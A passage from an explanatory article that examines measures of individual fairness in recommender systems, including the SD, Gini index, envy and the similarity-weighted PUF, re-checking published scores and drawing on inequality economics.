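| Item-based neighbours | 0.0396 | 0.0195 | 0.0205 | 0.9604 | 0.9618 |
| BPR | 0.0993 | 0.0299 | 0.0327 | 0.9007 | 0.9060 |
| NCL | 0.1298 | 0.0336 | 0.0376 | 0.8702 | 0.8790 |

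As long as fewer than half of the users have a hit, each additional hit raises the SD and lowers the Gini index. On QK-video, τ between the hit rate and the SD of precision is exactly −1, and τ between the hit rate and the Gini index is exactly 1. Rampisela and colleagues point out that no fairness measure has a τ of 0.9 or stronger, positive or negative, with the same effectiveness measure on all four datasets, so effectiveness scores cannot generally replace fairness scores. On QK-video, though, the hit rates are enough to work out both fairness rankings.

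The Gini index gives the more sensible result here, since a recommender that fails 96% of its users can hardly be called the fairest. But it gets this result by counting failures, which the hit rate measures more directly. Among the few users with a hit, precision was more equal with item-based neighbours than with NCL. The formula for zero scores gives a Gini index for these users of about 0.04 with item-based neighbours and 0.07 with NCL.

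The film data are less extreme, because about half of the users had a hit. On ML-10M, MVAE had the highest Gini index of precision, 0.74, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for the others. The difference again comes from misses, as MVAE's hit rate was 42% and the others' were 49% to 52%. Among users with a hit, MVAE's Gini index was 0.38, slightly below the 0.39 to 0.40 of the other six.

### Envy and the variety of recommendations

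MVAE on ML-10M and item-based neighbours on QK-video each had the lowest mean NDCG of the seven recommenders, the lowest SD and the highest Gini index. On ML-10M, MVAE also had the fewest envious users, 47% against 59% to 71% for the others, so the share of envious users ranked it fairest, as the SD did. On QK-video, item-based neighbours had the most envious users, at 91%, which made them the least fair by that measure, as by the Gini index.

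A likely reason is that the systems differ in how many different items they recommend. Rampisela reports this for four of the seven, as the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one user's list.

| Recommender | QK-video: catalogue used | QK-video: envious | ML-10M: catalogue used | ML-10M: envious | ML-20M: catalogue used | ML-20M: envious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item-based neighbours | 90% | 91% | 4.4% | 64% | 3.5% | 63% |
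| BPR | 63% | 84% | 14.5% | 69% | 11.4% | 70% |
| NCL | 20% | 56% | 8.6% | 66% | 7.4% | 69% |
| MVAE | 10% | 39% | 1.4% | 47% | 11.7% | 71% |

On all three datasets, whenever one recommender used more of the catalogue than another, it also had more envious users. This makes sense because a user counts as envious if just one of thousands of other lists would have been better by more than the tolerance. The more items a system recommends, the more likely one of those lists contains something the user would have liked. On ML-10M, MVAE drew all its lists from about 140 films, so other users' lists offered little that was new. The model with a single latent factor in Do and colleagues' paper avoided envy in the same way.

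The opposite extreme would be a system that recommends ten random videos to each QK-video user. Each video would then appear in five or six of the 3,514 lists on average, and the chance that it appeared in none would be below 1%. About 99% of users could therefore find a better list among the others and would count as envious, although the system treats everyone alike. The measure uses the hidden data on what each user likes to pick the best of the other lists, so it counts lucky lists as evidence of unfair treatment. Do and colleagues' online audit avoids this problem because it compares long-run averages of policies. If recommendations were random, everyone's policy would have the same average for a given user.

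### Checking the envy scores

Rampisela and colleagues appear to have swapped the labels of mean envy and mean maximum envy. This is an inference from the published numbers, based first on the share of envious users on Last.fm and now supported by further checks.

Mean maximum envy must be at least the tolerance, 0.05, times the share of envious users, regardless of the steps in which precision changes. For user-based neighbours on Last.fm, this minimum is 0.0326, but the reported score is 0.0025. The reported score is also below the minimum for the other six recommenders, and this holds on all four datasets.

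A user's largest envy also cannot be smaller than their average envy. Rampisela's formula doubles the average, so mean maximum envy must be at least half of mean envy. For the same recommender on Last.fm, half of the reported mean envy is 0.045, far above the mean maximum envy of 0.0025. This condition also fails in all 28 cases.

The reported mean envy is implausible in itself. For item-based neighbours on QK-video it is 0.0957, which halves to an average gain of 0.048 from another user's list once the doubling is undone. The users' own lists had a mean precision of only 0.0041. If this were right, a random other user's list would have served them more than eleven times as well as their own.

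Swapping the labels removes these conflicts. Mean maximum envy on QK-video is then 0.105 to 0.114 times the share of envious users, depending on the recommender. A typical envious user could therefore have gained one more relevant video, which is plausible for people with about three hidden videos each.

The rankings also suggest that the published labels are swapped. Mean maximum envy and the share of envious users both depend on each user's largest envy, so they should rank recommenders similarly. Across datasets, τ between them ranges from −0.52 to 0.81 with the labels as published, and from 0.81 to 0.90 with the labels exchanged.

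An error in the calculation could also have produced some of these conflicts. Rampisela's thesis contains the same scores, and its errata correct two other chapters but don't mention envy. Rampisela and colleagues give the address of a public repository for their code, which should be enough to determine whether there was an error.

If the labels are wrong, one of the paper's findings is wrong too. Rampisela and colleagues conclude that mean maximum envy is the least sensitive of all the measures, because it never exceeded 0.0052 and hardly varied between recommenders. They explain that another user's list generally doesn't raise precision by much. If the two labels were swapped, the least sensitive measure is actually mean envy. Their explanation fits mean envy better, since most of the other lists would not help a given user.

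Small scores also don't necessarily make a measure insensitive. On QK-video, the scores labelled mean maximum envy range from 0.0003 to 0.0014, a nearly fivefold difference, whereas those labelled mean envy differ by a factor of only 2.3. Multiplying a measure by 100 would widen its range without changing any ranking. However, reporting such small scores to four decimal places is a practical problem because it leaves only one or two meaningful digits.

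With the labels exchanged, item-based neighbours also had the lowest mean envy on QK-video, although it had the largest share of envious users. Its lists varied so much that nearly every user could have gained from someone else's list, but each could have gained from only a few lists, as in the example of the 500 couples.

### Computing times

On all four datasets, every envy measure took minutes to compute for each recommender, while the SD and the Gini index took at most a few hundredths of a second.

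| | Last.fm | QK-video | ML-10M | ML-20M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test users | 1,836 | 3,514 | 1,523 | 2,178 |
| SD or Gini index, seconds | under 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.03 | up to 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Each envy measure, seconds | 234 | 1,868 | 871 | 2,021 |

The SD needs one pass through the users' scores, and the Gini index needs little more than sorting them. The envy measures need a calculation for every ordered pair of users, which came to 12.3 million for the 3,514 test users of QK-video. ML-10M has fewer test users than Last.fm but took almost four times as long, probably because its users have many more relevant items to check each list against. The times for the three envy measures differ by no more than 0.1 seconds on any dataset. They share the pairwise scores, which take nearly all the computation, so calculating all three takes little longer than calculating one.

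A program could be much faster, at least for precision, if it went through the items instead of all pairs of users. User u's precision with v's list is the number of items in the list that are relevant to u, divided by ten, so the program could match the users each item is relevant to with the lists that contain it. On QK-video, this would skip the great majority of pairs, in which the list contains nothing relevant to the user.

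## Taking relevant items away from ten percent of users at a time

When the SD and the Gini index rank real recommenders in opposite orders, the rankings don't show which measure is right, because nobody knows how fair each recommender is. Rampisela and colleagues therefore also built a series of artificial systems for which they thought the right ranking was clear.

The first system gave each user ten items marked as relevant to them in the hidden test data. If a user had more than ten relevant items, the researchers picked ten at random, and if a user had fewer, they filled the rest of the list with random irrelevant items. They then gave 10% of the users lists with nothing relevant, calculated every measure, and repeated this with another 10% until nobody had a relevant item left.

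Rampisela and colleagues expected perfect fairness at the start, when everyone has the best possible score, and at the end, when everyone scores zero. They expected unfairness to be highest when half of the users have good lists and half have useless ones. The SD and the researchers' own measure, PUF, rose and fell in this way. The Gini index and the share of envious users rose considerably as more users lost their relevant items, mean envy rose slightly, and mean maximum envy hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the Gini index and the envy measures do not capture disparity, and either just reflect falling effectiveness or do not respond to it.

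### Two formulas for all-or-nothing scores

Suppose that a share p of users score 1 and the rest score 0. The mean is then p. The SD has its highest possible value for that mean, and the Gini index equals the share of users without a hit:

SD = √(p(1 − p))

Gini = 1 − p

| Users served | Mean | SD | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
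| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The SD is 0.3 both when nine users in ten get relevant items and when only one in ten does. It also rises unevenly, from 0 to 0.3 when the first 10% of users lose their relevant items, but only by another 0.2 when the next 40% lose theirs. The Gini index rises by 0.1 at every step until it becomes undefined.

These formulas fit NDCG, because every served user scores 1 if the relevant items come first. Precision is different, as Rampisela notes, because users with fewer than ten relevant items in the test data cannot reach 1. If the served users have a mean precision of a and an SD of b, the variance over all users is p(a² + b²) − p²a², which is highest at

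p = (1 + b²/a²) ÷ 2

The SD of precision therefore peaks before half of the users have lost their relevant items. If half of the users had two hidden videos and half had four, a would be 0.3, b would be 0.1, and the SD would peak when 56% of users still had their relevant items. If b were as large as a, the SD would fall from the first step. The Gini index of precision still rises in a straight line, but it starts above zero.

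### Equal scores with plenty of envy

A served user has the best possible precision, so they cannot envy anyone. A user with a useless list can nearly always find a better one among thousands of others, so the share of envious users should be close to 1 − p, like the Gini index.

The share of envious users should also stay high at the last step, where Rampisela and colleagues expected perfect fairness. If the researchers drew the irrelevant items at random, as they did when filling short lists, other users would have liked some of the items that were irrelevant to the people who got them, just as Ana and Ben would each have preferred the other's list in the first example. Users who all score zero are treated equally but can still envy each other's lists, so a high share of envious users is the correct result in this case.

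Mean envy should change much less than mean maximum envy, because most other users' lists are of no use to a given user. The published curves show the opposite, which fits the suspicion that the two labels are swapped.

### Does the Gini index only reflect falling effectiveness?

In this experiment, the Gini index always equals 1 minus the mean μ, and the SD also depends on the mean alone, as √(μ(1 − μ)). Each step both lowers the mean and changes how scores are distributed, so the experiment cannot show whether a measure responds to disparity or to effectiveness.

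Another experiment could separate the effect of inequality from that of falling effectiveness. In it, every user starts with ten relevant items and loses one at each step. Mean precision then falls from 1 to 0.9, 0.8 and so on, as it does when a tenth of the users lose everything at each step, but all users remain equal. The Gini index and the SD therefore stay at 0 until the last step. If the Gini index reflected only falling effectiveness, it would rise.

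The Gini index also responds to disparity when mean effectiveness is constant. If every user scores 0.5, the index is 0. If half of the users score 1 and half score 0, the mean is still 0.5 but the index is 0.5. The disagreement is about how a measure should change once more than half of the users have lost their relevant items, which depends on what one means by inequality.

### Absolute gaps and relative shares

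The expected peak at one half makes sense if absolute gaps matter. A served user always scores one point higher than a user with a useless list, and an even split creates the most pairs with that gap. Two randomly chosen users differ 50% of the time if the system serves half of them, but only 18% of the time if it serves 90% or 10%.

On a relative view, inequality depends on how users share the total benefit. When the system serves 90% of users, the worse-served half still gets 44% of the benefit. When it serves 50%, that half gets nothing, and when it serves 10%, a tenth of the users get everything. Relative inequality therefore keeps growing after the halfway point. The SD falls there, even though each step only takes all relevant items away from more users, which is another case of levelling down.

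Effectiveness scores are only partly comparable to incomes, because they have a maximum. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2025), in *Inequality Measurement for Bounded Variables*, illustrate the difference with ten people dividing a cake. The most unequal division gives one person the whole cake. But if nobody may have more than half a cake, the most unequal division gives two people half each and eight people nothing. With two cakes and the same limit, four people get half a cake each. Similarly, if scores must lie between 0 and 1, no distribution with a given mean is more unequal than one in which everybody scores either 0 or 1. Every system in the experiment except the first and the last is therefore as unequal as its mean allows, at least when scored by NDCG. Deciding which of them is least fair requires comparing the worst cases at different means.

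Philosophers and economists have disagreed about a very similar question, which is how inequality changes as people move one at a time from a badly-off group to a well-off group. Those left behind become more isolated, which can make inequality seem worse, but the well-off group also becomes less of an elite, which can make it seem milder. According to Permanyer and colleagues, Temkin argued that isolation could matter more at first and elitism later, so that inequality rises and then falls. This is the curve that Rampisela and colleagues expected. The economist Gary Fields argued that inequality falls and then rises. Both also saw a case for a steady rise and for a steady fall. The Gini index falls steadily as more people join the served group.

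Permanyer and colleagues choose a fifth answer, that inequality stays the same. In none of these cases could taking something from a badly-off person and giving it to a well-off one make the distribution more unequal, so they count all of them as equally unequal. They borrow a comparison from Temkin, in which two judges take a bribe in every case they hear. The two can be equally corrupt even if one of them hears fewer cases. Their measure divides the SD by the highest value it could have at the same mean:

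normalised SD = SD ÷ √(μ(1 − μ))

For all-or-nothing scores this is always 1, so its curve in the experiment would be flat. Normalising the Gini index in the same way also gives 1.

The spread of hepatitis B vaccination is a real example of the experiment in reverse. In the 152 countries that Permanyer and colleagues examined, average coverage of one-year-olds rose from 4% in 1990 to 88% in 2012. The SD between countries rose and then fell, while the SD divided by the mean fell throughout. Both trends were largely predictable from the rise in the average. Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007), in *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, describe how average coverage also limits the gap between rich and poor. The largest possible absolute gap is zero at 0% and 100% coverage and peaks at 50%, whereas the largest possible ratio falls as coverage rises. The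 normalised SD between countries, which allows for these limits, was stable at first and then declined. Vaccination rates therefore became more equal than the higher average alone would explain, but only later in the period.

### Counting hits or counting misses

A score with a maximum can also be expressed as a shortfall. If a user's precision is 0.9, the share of irrelevant items in their list is 0.1. The SD is the same for both, since the differences between users are equally large. The Gini index is not, because it now divides by the mean shortfall, 1 − μ:

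Gini index of shortfalls = Gini index of scores × μ ÷ (1 − μ)

If a researcher counts irrelevant items, the Gini index for all-or-nothing scores equals p, the share of users the system serves. It is 0.9 when the system serves nine users in ten and 0.1 when it serves one in ten, so the researcher would see inequality fall throughout the experiment.

The choice can also reverse a ranking of real recommenders. The following table applies the formula to the published precision scores for QK-video.

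| Recommender | Mean precision | SD | Gini index of relevant share | Gini index of irrelevant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCL | 0.0140 | 0.0376 | 0.8790 | 0.0125 |
| NGCF | 0.0134 | 0.0373 | 0.8850 | 0.0120 |
| User-based neighbours | 0.0122 | 0.0350 | 0.8906 | 0.0110 |
| MVAE | 0.0116 | 0.0343 | 0.8968 | 0.0105 |
| BPR | 0.0105 | 0.0327 | 0.9060 | 0.0096 |
| NMF | 0.0088 | 0.0293 | 0.9168 | 0.0081 |
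| Item-based neighbours | 0.0041 | 0.0205 | 0.9618 | 0.0040 |

The two Gini indices rank all seven recommenders in exactly opposite orders, and the index for irrelevant items gives the same order as the SD. The normalised SD of precision hardly differs between recommenders, staying between 0.31 and 0.32. For NDCG, it ranges from 0.57 to 0.63 and is lowest for item-based neighbours.

Health economists have argued about this problem for more than twenty years. In *On the measurement of relative and absolute income-related health inequality*, Clarke, Gerdtham and colleagues (2002) compared Sweden and Australia on the eight scales of a health survey. They calculated the concentration index, which resembles the Gini index but orders people by income to measure how concentrated good health is among the rich. When they converted the scores from health to ill health, the two countries swapped rank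 on two of the eight scales. With a version of the index based on absolute differences, no ranking changed.

Some economists see such reversals as a defect. Erreygers (2009), in *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?*, calls the classical measures one-sided and derives two that work for both attainment and shortfall. These are the variance and an absolute version of the Gini index, which does not divide by the mean. Lambert and Zheng (2011), in *On the consistent measurement of attainment and shortfall inequality*, only require the attainment and shortfall results to rank any two populations in the same order, not to be equal.

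Relative measures cannot meet even this requirement. Suppose one pair of users scores 0.1 and 0.2, and another scores 0.2 and 0.4. A relative measure gives both pairs the same inequality, because the second pair's scores are twice the first pair's. But the shortfalls are 0.9 and 0.8 in the first pair and 0.8 and 0.6 in the second, so any relative measure gives the second pair's shortfalls a higher inequality.

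In a talk with the same title, Lambert and Zheng (2010) also considered measures that split into inequality within and between groups. Of these, only the variance can rank scores and shortfalls consistently. This favours the SD, which always gives the same ranking as the variance.

Many economists want a measure of inequality to respond more strongly to a transfer between two poor people than to an equally large transfer between two rich people who are just as far apart. Lambert and Zheng proved that no consistent measure calculated only from people's distances from the mean can do this. The people with the lowest scores have the largest shortfalls, so a consistent measure of this kind cannot give more weight to differences at one end than at the other. A researcher who wants to give extra weight to differences among badly served users therefore cannot use the SD.

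Other economists deny that the reversals are a defect. In *Correcting the Concentration Index*, a comment replying to Erreygers, Adam Wagstaff argues that anyone who uses the index has committed to measuring relative inequality. In *Consistent Comparisons of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality*, Bosmans (2016) argues that it is reasonable to require the measures for scores and shortfalls to give the same ranking, but excessive to require them to use the same formula. For example, someone who wanted to count irrelevant items could still divide the mean difference by twice the mean share of relevant items, which would give the same result as the ordinary Gini index of precision.

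Kjellsson, Gerdtham and Petrie (2015), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Health Inequality Measurements*, conclude that researchers can measure inequality in three ways: in absolute terms, relative to attainments or relative to shortfalls. Each rests on a different value judgment.

In recommendation, there is a good case for counting relevant items, because they are what benefits users, and any system can recommend unlimited irrelevant ones. The case is strongest when most users get nothing relevant, as on QK-video, where between 87% and 96% of users had no relevant video in their lists. In that range, the SD falls as more users get nothing relevant, so anyone who accepts the expected curve as the standard of fairness has little reason to object when item-based neighbours ranks as the fairest recommender by SD.

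When a system serves almost everyone, shortfalls deserve more attention than scores. On the platform with 99 users who like blue items and one who likes only red items, the Gini index of scores was 0.01, which looks close to perfect fairness. The Gini index of shortfalls is 0.99, because one user has the entire shortfall.

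## What changes when similarity between users is counted

The user who likes only red items has nothing in common with the 99 who like blue ones, yet the SD and the Gini index compare this user's score with all of theirs. Rampisela and colleagues object that people with different histories cannot expect equally good recommendations, so a gap between their scores may be fair. Both measures count that gap the same as one between two people with the same history.

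Envy-based measures also don't account for similarity between users, but this is less of a problem for them. If Ben's list would suit Ana better than her own, it hardly matters whether Ana and Ben are alike.

### Why some users score lower

One reason is that users' histories differ in length. In slides for a March 2026 talk, Rampisela and colleagues say that different amounts of data lead to different performance.

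The number of hidden test items per user also matters, because it limits precision at k. QK-video has about three hidden videos per user, so even a perfect recommender would have a mean precision at 10 of only about 0.3. If half of the users had two hidden videos and half had four, the SD of its precision would be 0.1. The highest SD among the seven real recommenders was 0.0376, so the perfect one would rank as the least fair.

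NDCG removes this ceiling, but users with more hidden items are still more likely to get a non-zero score. If a recommender finds each hidden item with a probability of 5%, independently of the others, a user with one hidden item has a 5% chance of a non-zero score and a user with ten has a 40% chance, although the system is equally good at finding items for both.

Users with unusual taste do not necessarily have short histories. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) defines niche users as those whose preferred items are less popular than the median user's. On three datasets of visited places, reviewed businesses and books, the more active niche users made up about a quarter of users but accounted for 38.5% to 44.5% of all interactions.

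Unusual taste does not always lead to bad recommendations either. *Transparency, Privacy, and Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that nearest-neighbour and matrix factorisation methods gave less accurate recommendations to music listeners with tastes outside the mainstream than to others. However, a subgroup that liked ambient music did better on average than mainstream listeners, while a subgroup that liked hard rock did worst.

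### What a system owes to people with unusual tastes

Other researchers see worse service for users with rare tastes as a fault to correct. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, call it mainstream bias and attribute it to the way most recommenders learn. A system that relies on similar users has few good matches for these people. Mainstream users' many consistent ratings also dominate training, so the vectors for everyone else are less accurate.

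Their remedy uses the text of people's reviews. The model must predict ratings from a compressed version of each user's and item's reviews and also reconstruct the original text representation from it. This prevents it from discarding what is distinctive about a user. On Amazon and beer reviews, predictions improved significantly for non-mainstream users and stayed about as good for others. *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) instead gives non-mainstream users more weight in training, which also made quality more even across users.

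These results weaken the comparability objection where it concerns taste. A recommender cannot change how many items a researcher has hidden, and a short history limits what any system can infer about a person. But rare taste is mainly an obstacle for systems that learn only from similar users, and the platform chooses whether to use such a system.

Bad service can also make the difference between users grow. Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stay or Stray*, model a platform with a majority and a niche class of users. The recommender guesses from a user's features which class of items the user prefers. Right guesses make users of that class more likely to come back, wrong ones make them less likely to, and the recommender keeps learning from whoever turns up. If both classes start out equally likely to visit, the niche users begin to drift away once the majority's share of the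 population exceeds

p* = b ÷ (a + b)

Here b is the squared length of the niche class's average feature vector, and a, which must be positive, is the inner product of that vector with the majority's average vector. Both are measured after a rescaling that depends on the data. If a is half of b, the threshold is two thirds. The threshold falls as the niche users' features become more similar to the majority's, so a small majority is enough to crowd out users who have similar features but different preferences.

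Shashidhar and colleagues also fitted the model to about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform, where listeners with niche preferences were disproportionately likely to leave. The logs are consistent with the model but do not prove that bad recommendations drove these listeners away. If bad recommendations did, the platform's SD would tend to improve as its worst-served users left, because researchers can calculate it only for the users who remain.

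### Comparing the recommended items

The oldest of the measures discussed here that takes similarity into account ignores effectiveness altogether. Wu, Erickson and colleagues (2022), in *Equipping Recommender Systems with Individual Fairness via Second-order Proximity Embedding*, require that similar users receive similar items. Their unfairness score, UF, works as follows:

1. Calculate the similarity of every pair of users. One part is the Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both histories divided by the number in at least one. The other part compares how the two histories are distributed over genres.
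2. Keep only the pairs whose similarity is more than one SD above the average.
3. For each of these pairs, compare every item in one list with every item in the other and average the distances between the items' vectors.
4. Multiply each pair's similarity by this distance, add up the products and take the logarithm.

This calculation does not use relevance. UF is low when two jazz fans get similar lists, even if only one of them likes the albums, and high when they get very different lists, even if they love their lists equally.

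Step 3 also makes UF penalise variety within lists. Suppose two users receive the same ten items, and any two different items are at a distance of 1. Only ten of the 100 comparisons match an item with itself, so the distance between the identical lists is 0.9. A system could therefore lower UF by recommending ten nearly identical items to everyone.

Wu, Erickson and colleagues added a similar penalty when training their own recommender. On MovieLens data, UF fell from 11.00 to 7.34, while precision at 20 fell only from 27.4% to 27.3%. If UF uses the natural logarithm, the sum inside the logarithm fell by 97%. Part of this drop may have occurred without any change to the recommendation lists, because the model learns the item vectors itself and the penalty pulls together the vectors of items in similar users' histories.

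To compare different recommenders, Rampisela and colleagues replaced these vectors with records of who had interacted with each item. When they took relevant items away from 10% of users at a time, UF barely changed.

### Weighting score gaps by similarity

Rampisela and colleagues' own measure, Pairwise User unFairness (PUF), keeps the similarity but compares effectiveness scores instead of items:

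PUF = average of sim(u, v) × |S(u) − S(v)| over all pairs of users

The similarity, sim(u, v), ranges from 0 to 1. The experiments use either Jaccard similarity or cosine similarity, which is the number of shared items divided by the square root of the product of the two history lengths. A large gap between two users raises PUF a lot if they are similar but hardly at all if they are dissimilar.

In an example with three users, Ana and Ben have a similarity of 0.8, and Cleo has a similarity of 0.1 to each of them. Two of the three score 0.6 and the other scores 0.1.

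| Badly served user | Scores (Ana, Ben, Cleo) | SD | Gini index | PUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleo | 0.6, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Ben | 0.6, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

If Ben is the badly served user, the three weighted gaps are 0.8 × 0.5, 0.1 × 0 and 0.1 × 0.5, and their average is 0.15. If Cleo is the badly served user, the average is 0.03. The SD and the Gini index are the same in both cases.

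If every similarity is 1, PUF is simply the average gap between two different users. In terms of the Gini index and the mean score μ, that is

PUF = 2μ × Gini × m ÷ (m − 1)

The last factor appears because the Gini index also counts each user's gap of zero to themselves, which makes almost no difference with thousands of users. When similarities are left out, PUF is therefore a Gini index that is not divided by the mean, and it responds to absolute gaps, as the SD does. If a share p of users score 1 and the rest score 0, PUF in this form is about 2p(1 − p), which is highest when half of the users score 1.

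The PUF formula printed by Rampisela and colleagues contains a slip. It divides by the number of pairs, m(m − 1)/2, but its double sum counts each pair twice, once as Ana with Ben and once as Ben with Ana. Two identical users with scores of 1 and 0 would then have a PUF of 2, although the stated range is 0 to 1. Counting each pair once restores that range, but PUF can reach 1 only when there are just two users. The maximum is 2/3 for three users and close to 1/2 for large numbers of users, because at most about half of all pairs can consist of one user with a score of 1 and one with a score of 0.

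PUF also differs from the principle of Dwork and colleagues that inspired it. If the distance between two users is 1 minus their similarity, a pair with a similarity of 0.5 and a gap of 0.5 satisfies the principle but adds 0.25 to the sum. Two identical users with a gap of 0.2 violate the principle but add only 0.2. Averaging can also hide serious violations, as it does with mean envy.

### Artificial similarities

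To test whether the measures respond to similarity, Rampisela and colleagues combined real recommendations from NCL, one of their seven recommenders, with artificial similarities between users. They drew one value per pair of users from distributions of different shapes, rescaled the values to between 0 and 1, and assigned them to pairs at random. In the most skewed distribution, nearly all pairs of users are very dissimilar, as in the QK-video data.

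The SD of NDCG stayed constant because its formula doesn't include similarity between users. Rampisela and colleagues report it as about 0.2 for all datasets, though their score for NCL on QK-video is 0.12. PUF dropped almost to 0 under high skew, and they conclude that the SD can make a system look less fair than it is.

The drop follows from the formula. If similarities are assigned at random, PUF is approximately the average similarity times the average gap in scores. For NCL on ML-20M, the average gap is 0.229. The average similarity after rescaling is about 0.01 for the most skewed distribution and about 0.8 for the one with the most similar users, so PUF should range from about 0.002 to 0.18. The experiment confirms that PUF multiplies by similarity. Rampisela and colleagues disagree with those who want equal service for unusual users about whether it should.

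A second experiment deliberately assigned the similarities between users in the artificial systems where a growing share of users get nothing relevant. In the most-fair version, the most similar pairs had the smallest score gaps, and in the most-unfair version they had the largest. PUF stayed close to 0 in the most-fair version. In the most-unfair version it rose and fell but stayed below 0.2. UF was about 0.8 in both.

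The peaks can be estimated from the distribution used here. When half of the users have good lists, half of all pairs have a gap of 1. PUF is then about 0.07 if these are the less similar pairs, 0.11 if the assignment is random and 0.16 if they are the more similar pairs. Counting every pair twice would have given 0.32 instead of 0.16, so the program evidently counted each pair once, regardless of how the printed formula is written.

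Even the least fair arrangement therefore scores only a little over twice as high as the fairest. The least fair arrangement may also be impossible with real users. If Ana and Cleo each have a Jaccard similarity of 0.9 to Ben, their similarity to each other must be at least 0.8, but numbers drawn separately for each pair can break this rule.

### How much similarity matters for real recommenders

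Weighting by real similarities between users barely changed the ranking of recommenders on the film data. The table below shows this for ML-20M, using cosine similarity and NDCG. The average gap is twice the mean NDCG times the Gini index.

| Recommender | Mean NDCG | Average gap | PUF | PUF ÷ average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVAE | 0.1481 | 0.213 | 0.0532 | 0.249 |
| Item-based neighbours | 0.1538 | 0.219 | 0.0548 | 0.251 |
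| NMF | 0.1544 | 0.220 | 0.0552 | 0.250 |
| BPR | 0.1584 | 0.223 | 0.0559 | 0.250 |
| NCL | 0.1626 | 0.229 | 0.0576 | 0.251 |
| NGCF | 0.1649 | 0.232 | 0.0581 | 0.251 |
| User-based neighbours | 0.1711 | 0.240 | 0.0605 | 0.252 |

PUF was a quarter of the average gap for every recommender, so the two measures ranked all seven recommenders identically. On ML-10M the ratio was between 0.230 and 0.237, and only the two recommenders with the highest PUF swapped ranks. Similarity mattered more on Last.fm, where the item-based neighbour recommender had the fourth-smallest average gap but the highest PUF, although PUF scores there ranged only from 0.0132 to 0.0137.

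Rampisela and colleagues conclude that existing measures cannot replace PUF. The SD did rank recommenders somewhat differently from PUF (τ of at least 0.62). But the study did not test the unweighted average gap, which does not require similarities between users and would have been a nearly perfect substitute on the film data.

The table also shows that more effective recommenders were less fair by PUF. On ML-20M, τ between PUF and mean NDCG was −1. Across all the effectiveness measures, τ was −0.71 or lower on every dataset except Last.fm, where it ranged from −0.71 to −0.33. This happens because PUF isn't divided by the mean, so, like the SD, it falls when a system gets proportionally worse for everyone. Rampisela and colleagues argue that optimising for PUF need not reduce effectiveness, since a system that serves everyone perfectly has a PUF of 0, but a system that serves nobody also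 has a PUF of 0.

On QK-video, PUF was between 0.0001 and 0.0003 when computed with NDCG, and at most 0.0001 with precision. Users in this dataset have only about eleven recorded videos each, out of more than 6,000, so most pairs of users have no videos in common and a similarity of 0. Such low scores suggest almost perfect fairness, even though most recommendation lists contained nothing relevant. The item-based recommender that failed 96% of users again had the fairest score.

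### Which similarity?

PUF depends on how similarity between users is defined, and Rampisela and colleagues acknowledge that there is no single truth about what makes two users similar. Replacing cosine similarity with Jaccard lowers NCL's PUF on ML-20M from 0.0576 to 0.0343. They also tried including the genres of the films people had watched. PUF rose as genres received more weight, because people differ less in the genres they watch than in the particular films they choose. The order of the recommenders stayed the same, which is reassuring but would also be expected if the similarity weights hardly affect the order.

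PUF also depends on the highest and lowest similarities in the dataset. To avoid tiny numbers, the researchers rescaled the similarities in each dataset so that the most similar pair of users has a similarity of 1 and the least similar pair 0. Suppose the highest original similarity is 0.5 and the lowest is 0. If two users with identical histories then join the platform, the rescaled similarity of every existing pair is halved, and PUF falls by about half although nobody's recommendations have changed.

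Both kinds of similarity depend on users' activity as well as their taste. If all ten films in a newcomer's history appear among another user's 100, the two users' Jaccard similarity is 0.1 and their cosine similarity is 0.32. The newcomer may have exactly the same taste, but a bad list for them has little effect on the measure. This is partly deliberate, because the measure is meant to discount differences caused by a lack of data.

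PUF still counts some differences in score that come from the users' hidden items. It uses similarities computed from the training data, but the maximum precision a user can reach depends on the hidden items. Two users with identical training histories who get the same list can still score differently if one has three hidden videos and the other has one, and PUF gives that gap full weight. Rampisela suggests that differences in hidden items are one reason user-based neighbours, which relies on the same cosine similarity as PUF, was never the fairest recommender. It was the least fair on ML-20M.

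### Users who resemble nobody

A user with a similarity of 0 to everyone has no effect on the sum. On the platform with 99 users who like blue items and one who likes red ones, PUF is therefore 0, like envy.

The same can happen to a large group. Suppose half of a platform's users like popular films and score 1, the other half like obscure films and score 0, and the two halves have watched no films in common. PUF is 0 because users in the same half have equal scores and users in different halves have no similarity. The SD and the Gini index are both 0.5.

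Rampisela and colleagues concede that a system could score as fair on PUF while serving everyone with mainstream tastes well and everyone with niche tastes badly. They note that a measure of group fairness could detect this, and advise against replacing either kind of measure with the other.

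## Language-model recommenders that look fair to groups and unfair to individuals

Measures of group fairness can miss large differences within each group. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) applied the same formulas to the mean scores of groups and to the scores of individual users, using the same recommendations. They conclude that recommendations can be highly fair to groups but very unfair to individuals. However, dividing the users into groups at random would have produced much the same contrast.

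### The same formulas for groups and individuals

The recommenders were four general-purpose language models from 2024: GLM-4-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The prompt listed up to ten items from a user's history and up to ten the user had chosen later, then asked for ten more that the user would probably choose next. A second version of the prompt also mentioned three personal attributes, such as gender, age and occupation. A program compared the names in the model's answer with the user's hidden items and counted sufficiently similar spellings as matches.

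Rampisela and colleagues ran four models with two prompts on three datasets, ML-1M (films), JobRec (job applications) and LFM-1B (music artists), for a total of eight runs per dataset. They formed groups by combining the three attributes, so one group on ML-1M is working women aged 25 to 49. For the SD and the Gini index, each group's mean NDCG counts as one score, so a group of two people has as much weight as a group of 279.

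The following scores are for GLM-4-9B on ML-1M, with the prompt that omits personal attributes.

| Measure, calculated from NDCG | Between groups | Between individuals |
|---|---|---|
| SD | 0.055 | 0.330 |
| Gini index | 0.130 | 0.705 |
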